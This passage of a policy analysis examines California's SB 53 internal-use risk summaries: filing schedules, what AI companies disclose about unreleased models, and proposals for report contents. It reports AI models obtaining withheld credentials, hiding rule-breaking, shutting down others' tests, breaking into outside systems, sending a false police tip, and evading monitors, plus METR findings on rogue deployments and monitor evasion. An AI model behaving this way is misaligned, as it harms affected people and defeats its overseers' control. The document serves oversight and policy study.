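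SB 53 does not require companies to mention the Cal OES summaries in their frameworks, so OpenAI breaks no rule by leaving them out. But a company could easily mention them. METR (2025) published a framework text with a section headed "Internal use risk reports", and a company could use a similar section to state what prompts an assessment and how often it reports to the state. Readers could then judge whether the schedule looked reasonable without seeing the summaries.

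### How the schedule could have affected Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview shows how much can depend on the filing date. Anthropic made an early version available internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April. The filing dates in the table are hypothetical.

| Hypothetical filing date | A schedule that would produce it | Time since internal use began | Time from the announcement |
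|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Calendar quarters | 35 days | 7 days before |
| 30 April | Calendar quarters, with 30 days to prepare each summary | 65 days | 23 days after |
| 30 June | Every six months | 126 days | 84 days after |

The state would have learned about the model before everyone else only under the first schedule. Under the second, which seems just as reasonable, officials could have read Anthropic's public system card before they received a summary. That later summary might still have contained something new, since the company continued to use the model, but it would have come too late for officials to ask questions while nobody outside the company could see the model.

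The example assumes that the early version had passed the computing threshold and that there was an assessment to summarize. The second assumption is fairly safe. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic carried out a 24-hour review before making the model available internally, and that the review included checking whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous capabilities. This review looks like an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, although Anthropic might classify it differently.

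Whether a filing falls within a model's period of internal use is also partly a matter of luck. If companies launch models without regard to their filing dates, a 42-day internal period has about a 46% chance of including a quarterly filing, because 42 days is 46% of a quarter. With a filing every six months, the chance falls to 23%. A six-month internal period, roughly the length of GPT-4's, would normally include two quarterly filings. The three-month default therefore suits long periods of internal use much better than the shorter ones that Delaney and colleagues describe as more common recently.

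Even a filing within the period might not cover the new model. SB 53 does not specify how up to date a summary must be, so a company might base its 31 March filing on assessments finished by mid-February and leave Mythos Preview for the next quarter. Anthropic's voluntary risk reports, by contrast, must describe the company's models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication.

Anthropic's current policy on separate analyses could have required it to publish one before a summary was due under any of the three filing schedules. If the July version had applied in February, and Anthropic had determined on the first day of internal use that Mythos Preview posed significantly greater risks of the kinds the policy covers, it would have had to publish an analysis by 26 March. That is 12 days before the actual announcement and five days before the earliest hypothetical filing. But the 30-day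 deadline runs from the company's determination, not from first internal use, so if Anthropic had reached that conclusion in late March, the announcement could have come first.

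## What do public documents already say about internally used models?

The public knows a good deal about how some AI companies use unreleased models, almost entirely because those companies chose to disclose it. SB 53 requires a company to publish a report on a particular model only when it releases that model, so what outsiders learn about earlier use depends largely on what the company chooses to share.

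### What a transparency report must contain

Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish some basic facts when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date, the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses, and any general restrictions or conditions on using it.

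A large frontier developer must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps it took to follow the framework for that model. It can put all of this in a system card, the document of test results that companies often publish with a model.

None of these items mentions internal use. The developer must give the model's release date, but not the date its staff began using it. The developer also doesn't have to disclose which company systems the model could reach, how the company monitored the model, or whether employees also ran a version without the usual safeguards.

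For models that a company releases, the gap may be smaller than it looks. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a model's use, and the framework must cover internal use. If a company assessed a model's internal use under its framework and later released the model, a summary of that assessment arguably belongs in the transparency report. The company could argue that the report should cover only the risks of releasing the model, but the law contains no such limit. Even if the summary belongs there, the public would see the results only at release, possibly with redactions. The company would not have to update the report if it learned something worrying from using the model after release.

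### Models that a company never releases

Anthropic has publicly disclosed much more than the law requires. Its August 2026 risk report, which is 186 pages long according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), discusses two then-unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes "Model 1" as broadly similar to Mythos Preview and its successor Mythos 5, and "Model 2" as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

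Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model acting in ways its developer does not want) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models' capabilities.

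In the report, Anthropic also wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company judged that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe it had doubled the speed.

An outsider could therefore learn that Model 2 existed, roughly how capable it was, what employees did with it and how sure Anthropic was that it was safe. A confidential summary covering the same points would have added little to what the state could already read on the company's website.

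But Anthropic told Axios that it trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions" of models that it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Anthropic's voluntary policy requires a risk report to cover an internal model only if the company determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. The internal-use summary has no such condition, so if Anthropic assessed the catastrophic risk of using another exploratory model, and that model exceeded the computing threshold, it would have to send Cal OES a summary even if the assessment found nothing new.

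Voluntary reports can also leave out the most capable model a company is using. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report made claims only about Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview that same month, so until the company published its documents on that model in April, its latest public risk report did not cover the strongest model its employees were known to be using.

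### The weeks before a release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes in unusual detail how the company decided to let its own staff use the model. Anthropic had previously allowed internal use as soon as tests during training suggested that a version was ready. It worried that Mythos Preview might damage the company's own systems, so it added a 24-hour review.

During those 24 hours, only a small group could test the model, and the company kept it out of tools that let agents act on their own. Specialists in alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and security ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. For example, they ran the model on a week's worth of real coding requests from employees and tried to persuade it to steal its own weights, which it refused to do. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended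 going ahead. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation before lifting the block.

The review missed the most concerning behavior, which Anthropic writes emerged only later, during monitored internal use. Anthropic also writes that it had not known how much risk the early versions posed when it first gave them to staff. It counted a few dozen significant incidents inside the company, nearly all with early versions. In one, the model posted internal technical material publicly against an employee's wishes. In another, a researcher asked the model to stop one test, and it shut down similar tests that other people were running. Early versions also obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld and, in rare cases, tried to hide that they had broken a rule.

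Anthropic also explained why the review had failed. The company had not tested the model enough on the long tasks that worried it most, the worst behavior was too rare to show up in a small sample, and the short deadline encouraged testers to look for blatant failures. In a separate risk update, Anthropic examined six main ways the model might cause harm, most of which could begin inside the company. The six included undermining safety research, poisoning the training data of later models and running copies of itself without permission.

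A confidential summary would probably not have been much franker than this, but one sent at the end of March might have described the review and some of the early incidents a week before the system card appeared. Anthropic may not have finished investigating those incidents by then.

Anthropic also shared early versions of the model with a few external pilot users before that date, and *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that the company's launch partners had access well before 7 April. That essay is about Anthropic's voluntary policy, but the same facts matter under SB 53. If the model was above the computing threshold and the partners were mainly using it for their own work, Anthropic owed the public a transparency report by the time their access began. Access mainly for evaluation would not have counted as deployment.

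### Versions with fewer safeguards

Anthropic's system cards include some results for model versions the public cannot use. In a system card covering Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version scored in a range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called this result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for the model and measured its effect on simulated people.

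These results help outsiders judge what an unrestricted version could do, but the danger also depends on who can use it and whether the company's controls work. In the August risk report, Anthropic disclosed that one such control had failed for a long time. In May 2025, the company first released models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations with its models until April 2026.

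The public learned of this in August 2026, four months after the gap closed. It is unclear whether SB 53 required Anthropic to report it to anyone. Giving a model to contractors mainly so that they can help develop it is not deployment, so it would not trigger a transparency report. A missing filter is also not one of the four kinds of critical safety incident. The internal-use summary might cover it, but a company could argue that contractors helping to train a model are developing it, not using it internally. The opposite argument seems at least as good, because the risk came from people using a model that the company had not made available to them as customers.

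### Permissions and monitoring

Companies tend to give general descriptions of what their internal models do. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's disclosure that its researchers used its coding tool, Codex, to monitor and debug a training run. The disclosure shows that Codex was used in a sensitive process, but not whether it could change anything without a person's approval.

OpenAI has been more specific about how it monitors its internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the company monitored tens of millions of trajectories (records of the steps an agent takes during a task) over five months. No real conversation reached the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for serious misalignment, such as a model pursuing a coherent scheme of its own. About 1,000 reached the moderate level, many because staff were deliberately testing the system.

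The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others they had not. That is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, so the comparison doesn't show how often both they and the monitor missed something. The system checked actions after the agents had taken them, which limits how much damage it could prevent. A clean five months with coding agents is also weak evidence about other periods or other kinds of work, because OpenAI disclosed in September that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

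Anthropic's monitoring has had gaps as well. Its February risk report has sections on how the company monitors coding agents, reviews changes to its code and protects model weights, but Anthropic redacted one appendix completely. thezvi's list of failures disclosed in the August report includes an instance of unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources running without monitoring. Two weeks later, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal work by its frontier agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

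METR has published the broadest independent account. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and examined private information about how the companies used them. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

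METR also found that the companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behavior but varied in quality. According to Charnock and colleagues, one METR researcher spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring by acting in place of an AI model, and managed to disable or fool monitors with modest effort. METR thinks current models would find this very hard because monitors can read a model's written reasoning, and would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes.

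METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies and let them approve which non-public evidence it could publish, although they had no editorial control over its conclusions. Some of the most useful evidence may therefore exist only in those private reports.

The state may be entitled to summaries of outside assessments that companies receive in private. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use and doesn't limit this to assessments the company carried out itself. If METR privately told a company how the company's own agents might start a rogue deployment, and the danger reached SB 53's thresholds, the company would arguably have to summarize that finding for Cal OES. This is an inference from the wording, and a company could respond that the Legislature meant only assessments by the company itself.

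METR's *Frontier Risk Report* gives the public some independent evidence about internal models at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. METR has also worked with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. The report did not cover xAI, so it provides no direct evidence about xAI's internal models. That does not mean xAI publishes less than the others or has weaker controls, and Google's and Meta's cooperation with METR doesn't show how much they disclose in their own documents.

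### Would the 2026 incidents have to appear in any report?

On 9 September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. One model deleted a real company's records. Another, Mythos 5, published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. A third, an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5, broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped once it identified them as real. When Anthropic re-ran parts of that test, the model usually continued the attack, so the company thinks it may have been lucky that the model stopped the first time.

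A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious events. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained restricted data and got around limits on its own web tool. In one case it sent a police department a false tip about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the government agencies whose websites were involved, including some state and local ones. It did not name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal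 Tests* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed no deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, so the only kind of critical safety incident that could apply is a model deceiving its developer.

| Events | Did a model deceive its developer? | Is it a critical safety incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins during cybersecurity tests | Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight | Probably not |
| Unintended actions on websites | Perhaps, where Claude got around a limit on its own tool | Almost certainly not, given the minimal impact |
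| Early versions of Mythos Preview hiding broken rules | Yes, in rare cases | Arguable |

Whether the clause covers the break-ins is less clear than Anthropic's finding suggests. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it wasn't, and Anthropic found weak signs that these statements did not always match the model's internal state. One of the company's newer monitors would have missed the incident because the model's reasoning would have misled the monitor. That could count as a deceptive technique that subverts monitoring. But the clause requires deception "against the frontier developer", and a model that convinces itself of a convenient belief is not clearly deceiving anyone else.

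Mythos Preview comes closer to a reportable incident. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, early versions knowingly broke rules and then tried to hide it. To count as an incident under SB 53, this must also have happened "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Anthropic believed the model was only trying to finish its tasks and rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low, but higher than for its previous models. SB 53 does not define "materially" or specify what the increase should be measured against, so a company could reasonably decide either way. Incident reports are also confidential, so nobody outside Anthropic and the state can tell whether the company filed one.

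A transparency report would not reliably cover such events either. Anthropic ran these cybersecurity tests before releasing models, but it identified the break-ins only when it searched its records in the summer of 2026, too late to include them in the reports on models it had already released. Anthropic may never have to publish a report on the internal research model.

Of the documents SB 53 requires, the internal-use summary is the most likely to mention the break-ins, though it might not. A company might classify a cybersecurity test as development rather than internal use, and the law requires summaries of assessments, not a list of incidents. But Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its estimate of misalignment risk in August. Its assessment covered models that its own staff used heavily, so the company would find it hard to summarize that assessment honestly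 without mentioning the incidents. A company could, however, leave incidents as minor as the October events out of its catastrophic risk assessments altogether, in which case SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to tell anyone about them.

A company cannot report an incident it has not discovered. One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Even an honest summary sent to Cal OES in the first half of the year would have left out the January break-in.

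Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September it thought the models' reasoning had been biased and their behavior reckless, and it regretted making such strong claims about what they believed. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, in both voluntary and required documents, but excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The July account probably qualifies as one, but officials who relied on it would still have had too reassuring a picture for about six weeks.

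### Are the unreleased models much stronger?

In November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that more than two dozen sources said the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. According to the summary in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), the sources described internal systems far more capable than anything Anthropic or OpenAI had released. They said the most advanced systems were hard, and in some cases impossible, to contain or control even in internal tests.

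That account is much more alarming than Anthropic's August report, which described the strongest internal model as only somewhat better than Mythos 5. The two don't necessarily conflict, since the August report covered the company's models as of 15 July, four months before the Axios story. Anonymous employees may also be more worried than their colleagues, and "far more capable" is not a measurement. Still, the number of sources makes the story hard to dismiss, though outsiders have no document from either company to check it against.

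Anthropic's next regular risk report may not appear until mid-February 2027, although its policy could require a separate analysis of a much riskier model before then. A company that reports to Cal OES by calendar quarter would send its next summary by the end of December. If these models are above the computing threshold and the companies have assessed the catastrophic risk of using them, officials should learn about them then, even if the public does not.

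According to Faisal, staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, offer narrower products or stop training more powerful models. Neither company has announced a decision. If either company kept its strongest models for internal use, the internal-use summary might be the only risk report SB 53 ever required on them.

### What only a confidential filing could contain

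Few facts about internal use are too dangerous to publish in any form. Anthropic has disclosed the existence of a stronger unreleased model, the failure of a safety review and an 11-month gap in its biological weapons filters. It withheld narrower details, such as the names of affected organizations and the contents of a redacted appendix. Such details belong in a confidential filing, if they belong in a report at all. A current weakness in a company's monitoring, or the existence of a model that competitors don't yet know about, also belongs there. But a company could leave most of these details out of its confidential summary too.

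A summary could contain many facts that companies simply have not published, though how many depends on the company. Anthropic's would mainly add earlier information, redacted details, and assessments of internal models that its voluntary reports don't cover. OpenAI's could include how often its monitors miss something and how it assesses unreleased models between its occasional disclosures. METR's findings give the state a starting point for questions to Google and Meta, but a summary would have to connect those findings to the models each company is using now. A summary from xAI could be even more valuable because METR's study did not cover the company, but that depends on how much xAI discloses about internal use in its own documents.

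These differences could change quickly, because most of the public information is voluntary. Anthropic wrote the policy that requires its risk reports and can change that policy. If it stopped publishing the reports, a summary that now largely repeats public information could become the only way anyone outside the company would learn of a model like Model 2.

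## What would an informative summary contain?

SB 53 doesn't specify what a company must put in its internal-use summary, so two companies with similar models could send the state very different documents. Researchers have proposed detailed contents, but companies don't have to follow their proposals.

### What the state asks for

The California Legislature was more specific about incident reports than about internal-use summaries. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's guide to the act, lists four things a company must include in an incident report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. For the summaries, section 22757.13, which Counsel Stack reproduces, only requires Cal OES to set up a confidential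 way to submit them.

On its public web page, Cal OES quotes section 22757.12(d) in full and links to its portal, but it gives companies no template, list of fields or guidance on length. The form behind the link may ask for more. On the same page, the agency calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" by frontier developers, which will be hard to achieve if each company decides what to report.

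Two documents from November 2026 could influence future guidance, though neither binds companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, argues that California's early decisions about implementing SB 53, such as how detailed companies' frameworks should be and how the state should sort information about incidents, will shape how it manages AI risks for years. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), a press release of 18 November, presents expert recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards and require transparency about automated AI research. If the Legislature adopted these recommendations, companies might have to answer some of the questions that they can now leave unanswered in a summary.

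The word "summary" presumably requires a company to say at least what it assessed and what it concluded, and SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements limits what the company can leave out. But one paragraph could probably satisfy both requirements.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues designed their guide to fill this gap for California, New York and the European Union at once. They want each report to make a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The company would consider two sources of danger: an AI model that misbehaves on its own initiative, and an employee or contractor who misuses or steals a model. For each, it would examine means, motive and opportunity.

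| Source of danger | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving AI | Scores on tests of hacking and AI research; share of the company's real coding tasks the model can complete; ability to hide its reasoning | Behavior when the model seems to be unwatched; cases of cheating on tasks; internal signs of deception | The model's permissions; how much of its code goes into use without human review; share of known bad behavior that monitors catch |
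| Malicious insider | How much the internal model helps with weapons, compared with public models; how easily staff can get around its refusals | Background checks for high-risk jobs; security violations; number of people flagged as possible risks | Number of people with each kind of access; whether the company logs every use; results of simulated insider attacks |

Evidence about an AI model's means starts with standard tests, but Delaney and colleagues also want measures from the company's own work, because public tests may not show what a model can do inside its systems. They suggest comparing how well people, AI models and mixed teams do the same research tasks, and comparing what the company spends on running AI researchers with what it pays human ones. The company must also check for "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, because a low score is reassuring only if it reflects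 the model's full ability.

The company would also report whether people can still follow the model's written reasoning, which monitors often depend on. Training can make that reasoning harder to follow. Delaney and colleagues report at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally rewarded or penalized models during training for what they wrote in their reasoning, which can teach a model to leave unwelcome thoughts out. The incidents affected Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic was unsure how much the Mythos Preview incident had changed that model's reasoning.

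Motive is harder to measure. One method is a "honeypot" test, where researchers give a model what looks like an unwatched chance to act against the company. A model that suspects a test may behave well for that reason alone, so the guide also calls for real cases of concerning behavior during internal use. It includes even minor cases so that warning signs reach the regulator before the company has confirmed that anything is wrong. If another company's model has seriously misbehaved, the company should explain in its report why the same thing is unlikely to happen with its own.

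A company can measure opportunity by instructing a model to get past its controls and counting how often it succeeds. It can also train a model to be a saboteur and measure how often its monitors detect the sabotage. Both tests produce a number that an official can understand without knowing how the monitors work. If a model gets past controls that looked adequate on paper, the company should have less confidence in its other untested assurances.

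To assess the risk from insiders, the guide recommends controlled experiments on whether an internal model gives people more help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons than a public model would. It also recommends reporting how many people can use versions with reduced safeguards, such as the helpful-only models that companies use in testing. An insider may have outside help, so the simulated attacks should include one by an employee working with a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic acknowledged in its February 2026 risk report that it could not yet defend against sophisticated insiders, and Delaney and colleagues cite this as evidence that even leading developers have gaps in their defenses against insiders.

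These three kinds of evidence differ in how long they stay useful. An argument that a model lacks the means to cause harm weakens as models improve and become too capable for the tests, as Anthropic's Model 2 did. Arguments about opportunity last longer if the company keeps attacking its own controls, though a model that is better than people at software and hacking might find weaknesses they missed. Delaney and colleagues therefore expect motive to matter most in the long run, though it is the hardest of the three to measure today.

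The guide asks a company to show that using the model internally is not meaningfully more dangerous than the AI systems and other tools already available to the public. This is more manageable than proving the model harmless, but the comparison could hide a risk that SB 53 covers. Suppose an internal model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, and a rival has released a model that does the same. The internal model may add little risk, so a company that reported only added risk might leave this capability out. SB 53 would still cover the risk, because the statute excludes information only if it is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model.

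Delaney and colleagues also ask companies to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and to give their reasons for omitting any evidence. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, it skipped some sabotage tests and explained that the model was too limited as an agent for them to be necessary. Without such an explanation, an official can't tell whether a company had a good reason to skip a test, forgot it, or preferred not to run it.

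### When should the company update its report?

The guide gives companies three questions to decide what to send and when.

The company first asks whether a system poses more risk than any it has released. A system could pose more risk because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes misbehavior harder to rule out. Fixing a bug or adding a single tool would not normally count. If the system does not pose more risk, the company has to submit only its ordinary legal filings.

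If the answer is yes, the company checks whether its previous safety case still holds. It does not hold if the means, motive or opportunity for harm has increased. A serious unexpected incident should also prompt a new safety case. The company then has 14 days to send an update, which should be comprehensive if the old argument has largely failed and can be shorter if only part of it has. A company with no safety case has to write one.

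Even if the old argument still holds, the company reports again once three months have passed since its last report, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

Under the 14-day rule, a report on Mythos Preview would have been due by 10 March if the period had started on 24 February, when Anthropic first made the model available internally. That is four weeks before the public announcement and three weeks before a filing at the end of the calendar quarter. The report might have been too reassuring, since the worst behavior emerged only after Anthropic's initial review. But the rule about unexpected incidents would then have required an update, whereas a company following SB 53's default schedule could wait for its next quarterly filing.

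The rule still relies on the company to notice that its argument has failed. Someone who approved a model for internal use two weeks ago may be slow to conclude that the approval was based on a mistake.

### Capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance

Charnock and colleagues organize their proposal by the kind of information a company would disclose. Their list is more like a set of questions than an argument about safety, and they describe the drawbacks each kind of disclosure might have for the company.

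| Category | Examples of what a company would disclose | Possible costs |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; share of internal computing used to run them; scores on a few tests of AI research | Rivals learn about strategy or a coming model, and may speed up their own research; the tests are hard to run |
| Usage | The tasks models do; how long they work without human direction; share of changes to training systems that human experts review | Rivals learn about workflows or new uses; regulators or the public object to high autonomy |
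| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors models; how it has tried to defeat its own safeguards; results of tests for misbehavior | Attackers learn about weaknesses; poor results damage the company's reputation |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; how the company responds to concerning behavior; how often it reviews its rules | Weak rules embarrass the company; staff may avoid looking for problems that they would have to disclose |

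The questions about usage may be the most valuable, because they connect a model's abilities to the damage it could do. A model that works unsupervised for days on the code that trains its successor poses a different risk from an equally capable model that answers employees' questions. The share of computing devoted to internal models could also be a sign that a company is automating its research, before this is visible in its products.

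If a company will answer only a few questions, Charnock and colleagues would ask these four: what concerning behavior it watches for and how it plans to respond, how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models, what safeguards it uses, and what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. They think the answers would be valuable and take relatively little effort to provide.

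Incidents are a significant omission from this shortlist. A company could answer all four questions without mentioning one, because the questions cover how it would respond to bad behavior, not what has already happened. Charnock and colleagues write elsewhere that information about recent incidents would help outsiders judge how often risks materialize. Any shortlist should include incidents, especially after a year in which companies repeatedly discovered that their models had done things their tests had not predicted.

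Charnock's team wants companies to report after a significant change in internal use or after 90 days, whichever comes first. They also want a company to report each new use of a model on privileged work, even if it believes that its existing safety case covers the risk. For example, a company might assess a model that writes code, then start letting it decide which safety tests to run. Under the guide by Delaney and colleagues, the company could judge that its safety case still held and wait for the next quarterly report. Charnock's team would want the company to report the new use immediately if it was significant. But such changes may be frequent, and companies could respond with rushed or careless reports.

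### Which models count, and what should stay confidential?

The two proposals would produce different summaries from the same company, largely because Delaney and colleagues select models by their risk relative to public models, while Charnock and colleagues select them by the work the models do.

A released model might generate most of the training data for its successor. If employees use the same version as customers, the model itself is no riskier than a public system, so the first approach could leave it out, but the second would include it. The reverse would be true of an unreleased model that only drafts marketing copy, although Charnock and colleagues think that unreleased models will nearly always do some privileged work as well.

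SB 53's duty would cover both models if they were frontier models, so a company that used either definition to decide which models to report on could leave out assessments it must summarize. Delaney and colleagues recommend a brief report for every model above the computing threshold, which would partly solve this problem.

The proposals also differ on which information should be public and which confidential. Delaney and colleagues want a separate confidential annex for evidence about insider threats, because details of vetting, access rules and monitoring could help the people the company is trying to stop. They point out that, for the same reason, companies rarely publish penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into their systems. They would put evidence about misbehaving AI in the main report, which is more suitable for a redacted public summary.

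Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public a general account in every category of information, and giving regulators and trusted outside evaluators the details. They also distinguish methods that shape a model's behavior, which are usually safe to describe, from safeguards that catch violations, which may not be.

This second distinction handles some information better. The same monitor may detect both sabotage by an AI model and wrongdoing by a malicious employee, so publishing what it misses would help both evade it. Delaney and colleagues recognize part of the problem and advise companies to consider whether misbehaving AI systems could read what the companies publish. But dividing information by source of danger could still put a sensitive weakness in the public part.

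An annex for the most sensitive material would let a company publish the main document without rewriting it, and let Cal OES give the most sensitive pages to fewer people than the rest. The company does not need an annex to keep information from the public, because SB 53 already exempts the whole summary from public records requests.

### METR's example of a quarterly report

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might build these reports into the public framework that SB 53 requires. METR wrote it from the perspective of a fictional developer and says it is an example, not a recommendation or the state of the art. In a section on internal use, the developer promises to report every three months to Cal OES and the European Union's AI Office, among others.

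The reports would cover all the frontier models the company uses internally, whether or not they are public, and models in early development that it expects to be at the frontier. They would discuss theft, misuse by employees and models that pursue unwanted goals. They would also address whether using AI for research could make capabilities grow faster than people can oversee them. This last risk involves no bad actor, so it does not fit easily into a framework of means, motive and opportunity.

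METR would also have the company describe in each report the models it expects to develop over the next three months, state whether it has reason to think the pace of progress will at least double, and forecast when its models will reach its next danger thresholds. A quarterly account of the past may be out of date when officials read it, so a forecast could be more useful to them than another test score. But forecasts are likely to be wrong sometimes, and a company may be reluctant to put them in writing.

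Another item is the share of its computing that the company uses for projects it keeps secret from most of its staff. If few employees know about a project, few can report a problem with it. Neither of the other proposals covers this directly.

METR would also have outside assessors see the unredacted report and the company's planned redactions, and judge whether the redactions were appropriate. SB 53 requires no such review, and how far the state could verify a summary without one is a separate problem.

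### One quarter, two summaries

An invented company shows how much the contents matter. Quillmere is a large frontier developer whose best public model is Heron 3. Since January 2027 its staff have also used Heron 4, an unreleased frontier model. At the end of March the company sends Cal OES this summary:

> In the first quarter, Quillmere assessed catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models under its frontier AI framework. The assessment considered weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Quillmere concluded that its safeguards keep these risks at an acceptable level, and it will continue to monitor them.

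This might be enough, because it identifies an assessment, lists the subjects and gives the result. If the assessment had found a serious weakness, the Attorney General could argue that omitting it was misleading, but someone would first have to know about the weakness.

Quillmere could instead have written the following, using the kinds of evidence that the three proposals recommend:

> Our staff have used Heron 4, which we have not released, since 12 January. It completes 71% of a fixed set of real coding tasks from our company, compared with 54% for Heron 3. Of our employees, 340 can use Heron 4, 22 can use a version without safeguards, and nine can reach the servers that store its weights. Heron 4 writes training code and generates training data. This quarter we adopted 48,000 of its changes to our training code. People reviewed 62% of them first, and only another AI model reviewed the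 rest. Half of Heron 4's tasks ran for less than 40 minutes without supervision, but 5% ran for more than eight hours, and the longest ran for 31 hours. We logged 57 incidents in which Heron 4 got around a restriction. Our monitors caught 49, and employees reported the other eight. In the most serious incident, Heron 4 found a password in a log file and used it to open restricted data. We have changed the password and now remove passwords from logs. To test our monitors, we planted 200 acts of sabotage, and the monitors caught 174. We judge the catastrophic risk to be low. The strongest reason to doubt this is that our longest safety test lasted six hours, and many real tasks run for longer.

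| An official's question | Short summary | Fuller summary |
|---|---|---|
| Is the company using a model that the public can't? | No answer | Yes, since 12 January |
| How many people could misuse an unrestricted version? | No answer | 22 |
| Could the model alter its successor without a person noticing? | No answer | Possibly: no person reviewed 38% of its code changes, and monitors missed 13% of planted sabotage |
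| How long could a problem continue before a person looked? | No answer | Possibly more than a day |
| What is the weakest part of the company's argument? | No answer | Its tests are shorter than some of the model's real work |
| Is the risk increasing? | No answer | Unclear until the next summary |

The figures are more useful together than separately. Human review of 62% of changes still left 18,240 without human review, or about 200 a day. An official who also knew that the monitors missed 26 of the 200 planted acts could ask which changes people didn't review and whether any of them affected safety tests. Quillmere could answer in perhaps an hour, but an official with only the short summary would have no reason to ask.

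Even the fuller summary leaves much uncertain. Fifty-seven incidents could mean that Heron 4 is badly behaved or that Quillmere is good at finding problems. If the number fell to 20 in the next quarter, the model might have improved, or the monitors might have worsened. Officials could more easily tell which had happened if Quillmere repeated the planted sabotage test each quarter. Planted sabotage may also be easier to catch than a capable model's own attempts, so 87% is probably not the rate at which the monitors would catch real sabotage.

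Comparing companies would be harder still, because another developer might count only successful attempts to get around a restriction, or treat 100 small changes as one. This is the best reason for Cal OES or the companies to agree on a template, as Delaney and colleagues suggest. The template would need to define an incident, a code change and a human review, and these definitions would matter more than the length of the form.

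### Cost, trade secrets and security

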